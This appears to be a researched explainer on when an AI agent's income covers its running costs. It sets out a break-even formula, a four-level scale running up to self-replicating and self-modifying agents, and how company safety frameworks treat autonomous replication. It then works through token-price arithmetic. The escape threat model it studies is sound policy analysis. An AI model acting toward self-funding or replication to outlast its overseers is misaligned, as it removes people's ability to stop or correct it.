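# Falling AI running costs and the revenue an agent needs to pay for itself

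## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running code, reading websites or calling other online services, with little human direction. Normally a person or company pays to run it, and the agent stops when they stop paying. Cutting off payment doesn't stop an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs, so some researchers and AI companies have treated self-funding as one mark of dangerous autonomy. A self-funding threshold is a rule or test that applies once an agent's own income covers its upkeep (everything it must pay to keep running) or passes a stated sum.

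The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply, so an agent needs less income to support itself today than an equally able agent needed a year or two ago. This matters to anyone drafting a self-funding threshold or deciding whether an agent has crossed one, because the income required can change even if the threshold's wording doesn't.

### Agents, inference and tokens

The language model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program, usually called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in agents built at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes out some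 reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

Every pass through that loop uses inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, but inference costs money every time because chips have to process each piece of text. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word document comes to about 2,000 tokens. Agents tend to use a lot of tokens, partly because the scaffolding sends the history of the job back to the model at every step.

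Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on suitable hardware. They then pay to rent or buy the machine, and the cost no longer depends directly on the number of tokens.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "sponsor" for the person or organisation that supplies an agent's accounts, computing power and means of payment. A firm with a customer-service agent is a sponsor, and so is a student who pays for a coding assistant. Sponsors have a kind of control that needs no technical safeguard, because the agent stops when the money runs out, even if that happens only because they lost interest or went bankrupt. Qu and colleagues worry that this control ends once the agent buys computing power with its own income. The agent may then keep running after its operator has disappeared, without anybody having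 decided that it should.

An agent "earns" when customers send money to an account whose credentials its software holds, and it "pays" when the software issues instructions to spend the balance. Qu and colleagues expect cryptocurrency wallets to serve as these accounts, because whoever has the cryptographic key controls the wallet and no bank has to verify anyone's identity. A profitable agent is self-funding only if its software holds the credentials. Suppose an agent writes product descriptions that bring in $1,000 a month and costs $100 a month to run, but its owner banks the income and pays the bills. The agent is profitable, but the owner can still stop it by not paying.

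### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues express the point at which an agent pays its own way in a single line. An agent is self-funding when, over some chosen period,

```
E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry
```

E[R] is expected revenue, the average income one would anticipate over the period, which might be a day or a week. The right-hand side adds up running costs over the same period:

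- C_inf is the cost of inference, whether the agent pays by the token or pays for the chips that run the model.
- C_tool is the cost of external tools and services, including other companies' language models.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting servers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of making payments, which for Qu and colleagues means cryptocurrency transaction fees.
- C_retry is the overhead of failure: inference and service calls that went into attempts that came to nothing.

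An agent's upkeep is the total cost of running it, and its break-even revenue is the smallest revenue that covers that cost. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of an agent that earns $5 for work such as designing a poster and pays 75 cents to keep running. Its break-even revenue is 75 cents, and the remaining $4.25 is surplus.

A rule that copied the condition would still leave several choices to whoever applied it, including the period over which to compare revenue with upkeep. An agent with upkeep of $90 a week that earns nothing for six weeks and collects $700 at the start of the seventh has covered its costs over the seven weeks. But it fell short in six of them, and without $540 in reserve it would have stopped before the payment arrived. Qu and colleagues suppose that an agent keeps reserves against bad luck, but their formula does not include reserves. An assessor also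 has to estimate expected revenue by judging whether past receipts, perhaps only a few weeks of them, will continue.

The cost categories also overlap. Tokens used in a failed attempt could count as inference or retries, and a call to another company's language model could count as inference or tools. Either choice works as long as each dollar is counted only once. But an assessor who starts with the agent's whole token bill and then adds an allowance for retries will count the failures twice and set the break-even revenue too high.

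The formula covers only operating costs, so it leaves out what the developer spent on training the model and building the agent. That seems right for the purpose, since this money has already been spent by the time the agent is running, and nobody can stop the agent by withholding it. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire humans through online platforms to do physical work, but their formula has no obvious place for those wages, or for tax. Anyone adapting it for a legal or company rule would probably want to add a catch-all term for other operating costs.

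### Self-funding as the second of four levels

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of increasing independence. Self-funding is only Level 2, so paying its own way does not by itself make an agent hard to stop.

At Level 1, an agent can use tools and work through long tasks, but a sponsor pays its costs, and ending its process or revoking its credentials stops it. A Level 2 agent must be able to hold and spend money on its own, and its expected revenue must cover its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, and whoever controls that can shut it down no matter how much money it has. Level 3 agents can set up working copies of themselves on new machines, so shutting down one copy does not stop the others. Qu and colleagues express this as a separate inequality, which requires new copies to appear faster than others shut them down. At Level 4, an agent can also revise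 its strategies, tools and code and test the revisions, which lets it keep operating when websites change their rules or a line of work stops bringing in money.

The upper levels still depend on money. Under this scheme, a Level 3 agent pays for its copies out of accumulated surplus, so it has to pass break-even first. This makes a self-funding threshold appealing as an early warning. But the threshold will also include agents that a hosting company could quickly switch off, and a drafter has to decide whether those are worth covering.

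The four levels are a way of sorting agents, not a finding about how real agents develop. An agent could become able to copy itself well before it could support itself, if a sponsor paid for every copy. A rule based only on the agent's accounts would miss such an agent.

### How self-funding entered danger thresholds

In 2023 Kinniment and colleagues tested AI agents for a set of abilities they called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They defined a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, by itself, make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself, and recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They chose these abilities because it would be much harder to estimate the limits of what a system with all four could do. Its copies could use their resources to make more copies or to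 run faster, so an estimate of what one copy could do would be a poor guide to what thousands could do over several years.

That definition does not compare income with cost. Informal discussion of ARA in the same year included a stricter version, under which a system had to make more money than it spent on its own upkeep and computing power. The current cost of inference directly affects whether a system can do that, but has little effect on whether it can make money and buy computing power. The stricter version is close to Qu and colleagues' condition, except that it requires a surplus, while theirs requires only breaking even.

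Both 2023 versions concern what a system could do, regardless of what it is doing now. Kinniment and colleagues did not require that a system be able to escape its developer's control, because they wanted the threshold to remain useful if the model had already leaked. Applying their definition means testing a model, ideally before release, while applying a break-even condition to an agent already at work would mean looking at its income and bills. A drafter should decide early whether the rule is about an agent's ability to support itself or its actual finances, since a sponsor can go on paying the bills long after the agent becomes able to cover them.

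Google DeepMind brought the idea into company policy on 17 May 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced protocols for severe risks from future models. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model may pose heightened risk unless its developer takes precautions. One of these, "Autonomy level 1", covered a model able to acquire resources autonomously and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company reasoned that a shortage of resources would no longer limit such a model's activity, so misuse could grow to a large scale.

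In Qu and colleagues' terms, this wording combines parts of Levels 2 and 3. It includes an implicit cost test, because rented hardware has to be paid for, but the "resources" could come from a large enough gift instead of earnings. An agent that covered its own bills for years but never made a copy of itself would not meet this wording.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets a much higher bar. To meet its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, a model would have to be able to keep itself running, copy itself, resist being turned off, "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations" and break the law, and these abilities together would have to amount to causing severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An agent that only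 covered its running costs of a few dollars a day would fall far short of that definition.

OpenAI also made autonomous replication a "Research Category", which has weaker consequences than a "Tracked Category". For a Tracked Category, OpenAI measures models against set thresholds and requires safeguards when a model crosses one. For a Research Category, it commits to studying the threat and developing ways to measure it. The response it lists for autonomous replication is to convert the category into a tracked one. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure the capability and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how autonomous replication leads to harm was not yet mature enough.

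One fair objection is that a policy that applies only once the path to harm is well specified may apply too late, since part of what makes a self-sustaining agent worrying is that nobody can predict what it will end up doing. The argument for OpenAI's position is that a company cannot enforce a threshold it does not know how to measure. A break-even condition partly solves this problem because income and costs can be counted, but it measures something much narrower than OpenAI's definition.

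### What the company frameworks do with it now

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, no longer includes an autonomy level. It has capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and "stealth and situational awareness". The last concerns models that might undermine human control and does not involve money.

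Google still uses a cost comparison elsewhere. It sets one level at the point where AI can fully automate the work of any of its teams of researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The corresponding level in 2024 was for automating the whole process of AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". The cost condition is now easier to meet, because AI has to cost only about as much as people rather than much less. Falling inference prices bring models closer to this level, much as they bring agents closer to break-even.

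OpenAI's position is less settled. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still used the framework to classify the Astra model. Under the framework's 2025 text, autonomous replication is a subject for research and triggers no safeguards of its own. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "loss of control", which the company defines mainly by the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition does not mention whether the model can pay for itself.

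### Whether the law uses such a test

All the tests described so far come from researchers and companies, not from statutes. Qu and colleagues discuss law and regulation at some length but cite no law or bill whose effect depends on whether an agent covers its own costs. This is only weak evidence that no such law or bill exists. Anyone drafting a rule should search the law of the jurisdiction concerned before describing a self-funding test as new or claiming a precedent for it.

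According to Qu and colleagues, the law currently holds people responsible, whether they are developers, deployers or operators. They give the example of a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 allowed a product-liability suit over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against the developers of a chatbot. This approach works while someone identifiable is behind the system, but less well for an agent that has money and customers and whose operator abandoned it long ago.

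Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that people could sue them and courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. But they worry that people would use this to avoid their own liability. They prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while also holding liable those who enabled the agent or profited from it. Both approaches would need some way to tell which agents control their own money, but neither needs a line exactly at break-even.

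If a legislature or a company adopted the break-even condition as a rule, changes in running costs would alter which systems the rule covers, even if its wording stayed the same. This is called threshold drift. Qu and colleagues mention one model, MiniMax-M2.5, with a reported operating cost of roughly a dollar an hour, so an agent running on it around the clock would need about $168 a week to break even. At a tenth of that price, it would need about $17. An agent earning a steady $20 a week would fall far short at the old price but meet the condition at the new one, with the same abilities and the same customers.

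## Working out an agent's break-even revenue

A single hourly rate, like the one reported for MiniMax-M2.5, can show that the break-even point moves, but not whether a particular agent has reached it, because two agents on the same model can cost very different amounts to run. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 software tasks to agents with four kinds of scaffolding. The scaffolding had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed, but two popular commercial versions, Claude Code and Codex, easily cost twice as much as bare-bones ones. An assessor should therefore start from the agent's own records, not an average for its model.

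The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a period and write down what work the agent does in it. A month is convenient because servers and subscriptions usually charge by the month.
2. Count the tokens the agent used, separately for each kind that the provider prices differently.
3. Multiply each count by the posted price.
4. Add the costs that don't come in tokens, such as the server, paid tools and payment fees.
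5. Add the cost of failed attempts, unless the token count already includes them.
6. Add everything up. The total is the month's upkeep, and the agent breaks even when its revenue matches it.

If a marketplace or payment company keeps a percentage of the agent's income, the agent needs revenue of upkeep ÷ (1 − f) to break even, where f is the share taken and upkeep is all its other costs. With upkeep of $100 and a 10% commission, it has to bring in about $111.

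### Counting the tokens

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. Because the job's history goes back to the model at every step, most of what the model receives is text it has already processed. Providers keep the results of that processing in a cache. When a new request opens with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results and charge a lower rate. Park and colleagues write the cost of one model call as

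```
C = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O
```

R is the number of tokens the provider reads from its cache, W is new input that it processes and stores, U is new input that it processes without storing, and O is the model's output. Each p is the price per token of the corresponding kind. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input rate to store a token and a tenth or a twentieth of that ordinary rate to read it back. If reading costs a tenth of the ordinary rate, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once without caching. Without caching, it would cost ten times as much.

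In practice nearly all of an agent's tokens are cache reads. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed almost a billion tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cache reads made up 94.75% of them, cache writes 4.87%, output 0.36% and uncached input 0.017%. Someone who added up only the input and output fields in the usage record would miss more than 99% of the tokens, because the input field counts only uncached input.

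Claude Code can hand part of a job to a "subagent", a separate copy of the assistant with its own history. The same study also found that the main session's log recorded only the last model call each subagent made, so it understated the tokens subagents used tenfold. An itemised bill from the provider is a better starting point than the agent's own log, if the assessor can get one.

### A monthly budget, priced on three models

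A hypothetical agent runs day and night and makes 10,000 model calls in a 30-day month, or about 14 an hour. On average, each call reads 95,000 tokens from the cache, writes 4,000 to it and produces 1,000 tokens of output. The monthly total is a billion tokens, made up of 950 million cache reads, 40 million cache writes and 10 million tokens of output. The numbers are invented, but the mix is close to what Vartziotis and colleagues measured. Park and colleagues counted averages of 84 and 87 steps per session in two collections of real coding sessions, so 10,000 calls a month would cover about four long jobs a day.

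Suppose also that one attempt in six fails and the agent repeats each job until it succeeds. It then needs an average of 1.2 attempts per finished job, which adds 20% to the inference bill. The server costs $30 a month, the figure in *Agent Economics* (Kai, 2026), the published accounts of one autonomous agent. The agent also runs 2,000 web searches, which cost $20 at OpenAI's price of $10 per thousand. Payment fees add $5, a placeholder figure.

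GPT-5.6 Luna is the smallest of three models that OpenAI previewed on 26 June 2026. It launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with cache reads discounted by 90% and cache writes charged at 1.25 times the input price (Willison, 2026). On 30 July, OpenAI cut these prices by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). On OpenAI's price list, cache reads fell from $0.10 to $0.02 per million tokens and cache writes from $1.25 to $0.25.

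The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra as its leading model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as its cheap open-weight model. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for Astra, $0.40 for cache reads and $10 for cache writes. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists DeepSeek's own rates as $0.15 for input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, all of which double for seven hours each weekday. Those peak hours make up 35 of the week's 168 hours, so an always-on agent costs about 21% more to run than it would at off-peak rates alone.

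| Monthly cost | Luna before 30 July | Luna after | GPT-6.2 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads (950M) | $95.00 | $19.00 | $380.00 | $3.44 |
| New input (40M) | $50.00 | $10.00 | $400.00 | $7.25 |
| Output (10M) | $60.00 | $12.00 | $400.00 | $7.25 |
| Failed attempts (+20%) | $41.00 | $8.20 | $236.00 | $3.59 |
| Server | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Web searches | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
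| Payment fees | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Upkeep** | **$301.00** | **$104.20** | **$1,471.00** | **$76.53** |

The July cut lowered the agent's break-even revenue on Luna from $301 a month to $104.

The gap between models is less certain, because the table uses the same token count and failure rate for every model. Park and colleagues found that stronger models generally took fewer steps than a later version of Luna, so an agent on Astra could probably do the same work for somewhat less than $1,471.

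The posted price also depends on the service the agent buys. OpenAI charges twice as much for its faster service, 30% less for background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% less for those that can wait up to eight. An agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step can't make much use of these discounts.

### The price cuts of 2026

The Luna cut was one of several. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes from June to September, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since lowered the prices of their leading models again. The last column below shows what the same billion-token budget costs at each set of prices, excluding failures and other costs. It assumes that cache writes cost 1.25 times the input rate for every model, which is what OpenAI charges and what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1.

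| Model and date of price | Input | Output | Cache read | Billion-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 26 June | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $205 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $1,025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 21 August | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $780 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $295 |
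| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $1,950 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, current | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $1,180 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $975 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $590 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $1,950 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $1,238 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, current | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 | $990 |

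Only the Luna cut in July and the Sol cut in August lowered the price of a model already on sale. In the other cases, a new model was released at a lower price, and an agent had to switch to it to pay less.

The price of cache reads can make a large difference to an agent's running costs. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have the same headline prices, $8 and $40, but the budget costs $190 less on Fable because Anthropic charges half as much for cache reads. When Anthropic cut only that rate between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the bill for this budget fell by 37%. Woolf puts the saving at 70–75%, arguing that cache reads account for 96–99% of what coding agents spend on tokens. The 96–99% range fits cache reads' share of tokens much better than their share of cost. In the real sessions that Park and colleagues priced, cache reads' share of cost grew with session length and reached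 a maximum of 73%.

It's unclear how much of the July price cut reflects lower costs. OpenAI credited efficiency, citing a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency. Those two gains are far too small to explain an 80% cut, though the company also pointed to years of other improvements. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If OpenAI gave up some of its profit margin to match them, it could raise prices later to recover that margin.

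Prices sometimes rise. DeepSeek V4 Flash launched in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads, according to Woolf. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* later listed an updated version at $0.22, $0.66 and $0.007 off-peak, and twice that at peak times. The billion-token budget would have risen from about $11 to about $27. The model's replacement, V4.1 Flash, lowered it to $18. An assessor should therefore date every price and recalculate when prices change.

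### Why upkeep falls more slowly than token prices

The July cut took 80% off Luna's token prices but only 65% off the example agent's upkeep, because the server, the searches and the payment fees cost the same as before. This gap widens as inference gets cheaper. Suppose an agent spends $300 a month on inference and $30 on everything else. If token prices fall tenfold, its upkeep drops from $330 to $60, but another tenfold fall only reduces it to $33.

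In general, if token prices fall by a factor of k and the agent's work stays the same,

```
upkeep = F + V / k
```

where V is the original inference bill, including failed attempts, and F is everything that doesn't depend on token prices. However large k gets, upkeep never falls below F. The formula also gives a quick way to judge how sensitive an agent is to the next price cut: a small percentage fall in token prices lowers upkeep by that percentage times inference's share of the total. In the example, inference starts at 91% of upkeep, drops to 50% after the first tenfold fall and to 9% after the second. By then a further 10% off token prices would lower upkeep by less than 1%.

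Agents on cheap models are already close to their minimum upkeep. The example agent needs $76.53 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and $55 of that doesn't depend on token prices. Another tenfold fall in token prices would reduce its upkeep to about $57. The same fall would cut the Astra agent's upkeep from $1,471 to about $197. Future price cuts will therefore mostly lower the break-even point for agents on expensive models, which also tend to be more capable.

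The fixed part depends mainly on what the agent needs to keep switched on and what it buys from other companies. Even if another company runs the model, the agent needs somewhere to run its scaffolding, and a small rented server at $30 a month is enough. OpenAI rents out "containers", temporary workspaces in which a model can run code, at 3 cents per 20 minutes for the smallest size. Keeping one open all month would cost about $65. Paid searches, file storage and payment fees add more, depending on use.

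F is fixed only in the sense that cheaper tokens don't reduce it. An agent that works twice as much may need twice as many searches, and hosting companies can change their prices. An agent could also avoid some of these costs, for instance by reading free websites instead of paying for searches. If an agent runs its own model on rented hardware, the server and inference bills are largely the same expense, so the split between F and V has to depend on the hardware's price instead of a price per token.

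### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the example agent, on Luna after the cut and on GPT-6.2 Astra. Other costs stay at $55.

| Change | Upkeep on Luna | Upkeep on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $104 | $1,471 |
| Agent is active half as long | $80 | $763 |
| Each call re-reads twice as much cached text | $127 | $1,927 |
| Half of all attempts fail, instead of one in six | $137 | $2,415 |
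| 80% of input comes from the cache, instead of 96% | $148 | $3,291 |
| Caching stops working altogether | $307 | $10,039 |

Caching affects the break-even revenue far more than anything else. If it failed completely, the agent on Luna would need $307 a month, slightly more than before OpenAI cut the price by 80%. Caching can fail by accident because it works only when the start of a request exactly matches an earlier one, and a timestamp near the top of the instructions is enough to break the match. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, one developer complained of getting no cache reads after moving to GPT-5.6, and so paying ten times the expected rate on the reusable part of each request. Some agents also rebuild their context at every step by design, for example by fetching new documents and reordering them. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*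 (2026) found that cache reuse in such applications falls to 1% or lower.

Cache use varies a lot even on a single model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a page on a service that passes requests to competing hosts, gives the average price customers paid for input at each host. The averages range from $0.007 per million tokens at a host where 96% of input came from the cache to $0.21 at one where 31% did. Some of that thirtyfold gap probably reflects differences in how customers use the model. A host with a lower posted input price can also charge more overall. One that lists input at $0.21 and cache reads at $0.075 would charge about $87 for the billion-token budget, while one that lists them at $0.45 and $0.009 would charge about $45.

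After caching, the length of the agent's jobs has the largest effect. If a job starts with s tokens of instructions and each step adds a more, then over n steps the model re-reads roughly

```
n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2
```

tokens. With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 new tokens per step, a 50-step job re-reads about 1.7 million tokens and a 100-step job about 6 million. Twice the steps cost well over three times as much in re-reading. Vartziotis and colleagues saw the same growth in real use: in the longer sessions, cache reads per call rose from an average of 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. An assessor who watched only the start of a session would badly underestimate its cost. On some OpenAI models there is also a jump in price at 272,000 input tokens, above which input costs twice as much and output one and a half times as much.

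Active hours are simpler, but an agent also costs money while it waits for work. OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent around the clock, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check for tasks. That is 48 times a day, according to *reducing openclaw heartbeat token usage*, and each check sends the agent's instructions and files to the model again. If a check involves 20,000 tokens at the full input price, a month of checks costs about $6 on Luna and $230 on Astra. The full price is realistic if the cache expires between checks. OpenAI guarantees the cache for 30 minutes, or for 12 hours at a higher rate, and Anthropic's cheapest option lasts only five minutes.

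Failures add little to an agent's inference bill until they become frequent. An agent that repeats each job until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is its chance of success on each attempt. A drop in p from 90% to 80% therefore raises the bill by only an eighth, while a drop from 20% to 10% doubles it.

### Credits, subscriptions, unpaid help and start-up money

An agent may pay much less than the full cost of what it uses because a sponsor covers the rest. An assessor working from the agent's bank or wallet statement would then set the break-even point too low. It is safest to enter everything the agent uses at the price it would pay without help, and to record the sponsor's contribution separately. That contribution shouldn't count as revenue, because the sponsor can withdraw it.

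Free credits are the easiest to handle. When a customer has both free credit and money on account, DeepSeek uses the free credit first, so a new agent may appear to have no inference costs for weeks. Suppose the example agent on Luna has $50 in credits and earns $60 a month. Its cash costs in the first month are $55, so it seems to be self-funding, but in the second month it falls $44 short.

A temporary discount poses a similar problem but is harder to judge in advance. OpenAI's August price for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion with an end date. Anthropic's launch price for Claude Sonnet 5 was also supposed to be temporary, but the company made it permanent in August. It makes sense to use the regular price unless the seller has committed to the lower one.

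A flat-rate subscription can be priced far below the cost of the usage it covers. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* warns that OpenClaw can easily cost $50 a day on an expensive model, but found that a $10-a-month MiniMax subscription covered a lot of use. Part of that difference comes from using a cheaper model, and part may be a subsidy, since *Who is OpenClaw for?* argues that providers often charge subscribers less than their usage costs to attract customers. Subscription prices also don't have to follow token prices. In July, OpenAI left its subscription prices unchanged and instead let subscribers use Luna for fewer credits.

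If anyone can buy a plan for $10, it is reasonable to count $10 as the agent's inference cost, provided the terms allow autonomous agents and the agent can hold the subscription itself. But the provider can end the arrangement at any time. *Who is OpenClaw for?* reports that Anthropic was banning accounts that ran OpenClaw on a flat-rate plan, which left those users paying by the token. A careful assessment would give both the plan price and the per-token cost, and say which one it relies on.

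Unpaid human help includes money and time. The operator of the agent in *Agent Economics* pays its model bill of about $55 a month, which belongs in upkeep. Time belongs there too, valued at an estimated wage. If the owner of the example agent spends four hours a month checking its work and dealing with complaints, and a replacement would cost $25 an hour, upkeep on Luna nearly doubles, from $104 to $204.

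Some help can't sensibly be priced, such as when an owner passes an identity check for the agent or lets it trade through an account in the owner's name. Qu and colleagues list identity checks among the main obstacles to agents earning money on their own. If the agent can't buy a substitute for this help, it still depends on its owner even when its income covers every bill. The assessor should record that dependence alongside the accounts instead of inventing a dollar figure for it.

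Start-up capital is neither revenue nor a reduction in upkeep. It belongs in the opening balance, and if it was a loan, the interest and repayments go into upkeep. What it buys is time. An agent running at a loss can continue for

```
months left = balance / (upkeep − revenue)
```

With $1,000 and no income, the example agent would have lasted a little over three months on Luna at the old price, and it lasts more than nine at the new price. It can now run three times as long before anyone has to decide whether to keep paying for it, which a test based only on revenue would not show.

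## Measuring how fast the price of capability falls

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% a year to several hundredfold a year, and an agent's break-even revenue depends heavily on which one is used. The example agent on GPT-6.2 Astra spends $1,416 of its $1,471 monthly upkeep on inference. If that bill fell by 7% in a year, the agent would need $1,372 a month. If it fell 13-fold, the annual rate in one recent study of benchmark scores, the agent would need $164 a month.

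Most of these estimates are compatible because they measure different prices. Some researchers track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. Others track the posted prices of all the models on sale, or the average amount customers pay for a token. The units differ too. A 13-fold fall means the price drops to one thirteenth of its old level, or by 92%. Economists often give a log rate r, which means the price is multiplied by e^(−r) each year, so a log rate of 0.51 is a fall of about 40% a year.

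### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

The price of a fixed capability is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a stated level of performance. To track it, a researcher picks a target score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), then finds the cheapest model that scores at least that well at each date. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of those prices over time gives the rate of decline.

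In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, using about three years of per-token prices. One target was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched its score for $0.50, and in December 2024 Phi 4 scored much higher for $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and target scores, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

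The upper end of that range is uncertain because the steepest trend, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, depends on four models released within seven months. The estimates also depend on how the line is fitted. Using only the first and last prices in the GPT-4 example gives a fall of 27-fold a year instead of 40-fold, because Epoch AI's line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The differences are larger in *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where three standard ways of fitting a line to the same coding benchmark gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. These correspond to falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold a year.

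Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Its price data end in early 2025, so its figures are best treated as a record of past declines.

A price per token can also mislead when models differ in how many tokens they use. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, so one with a low token price can still cost more per question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark, they estimated

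```
log(cost) = b0 + b1·logit(score) + b2·t
```

where t is time in years, and the logit is a transformation that stretches out differences between scores near 0% or 100%. The coefficient b2 is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, reasoning that a buyer who cares about money would ignore the rest.

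The estimated price of capability fell roughly 5 to 10-fold a year. The fall was 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition maths problems, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real software engineering problems and is the closest of the three to an agent's work. The estimate there was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval ran from 0.7 to 32. A figure below 1 means the price rose, so these data are consistent with no fall.

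The software estimate also misses any past change in the price of cache reads, the rate that has the largest effect on a typical agent's bill. Cache reads made up a large part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them and used current ones throughout.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report written with Emberson for Epoch AI, is the most recent study of this kind. It covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill since 2023, and looks for the cheapest way to reach each score across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual falls of 7 to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16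 to 19-fold on maths.

Their main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. This cost about 30 cents a question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. They call the model o3, but that is the release date of the smaller o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above their average, so the example shouldn't be used as a typical rate.

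Roodman and Bye find that each level of performance gets cheaper fastest when it is new. Costs fall by 66% a quarter at first, which would be 75-fold a year if that pace held. Two years later they fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern across levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

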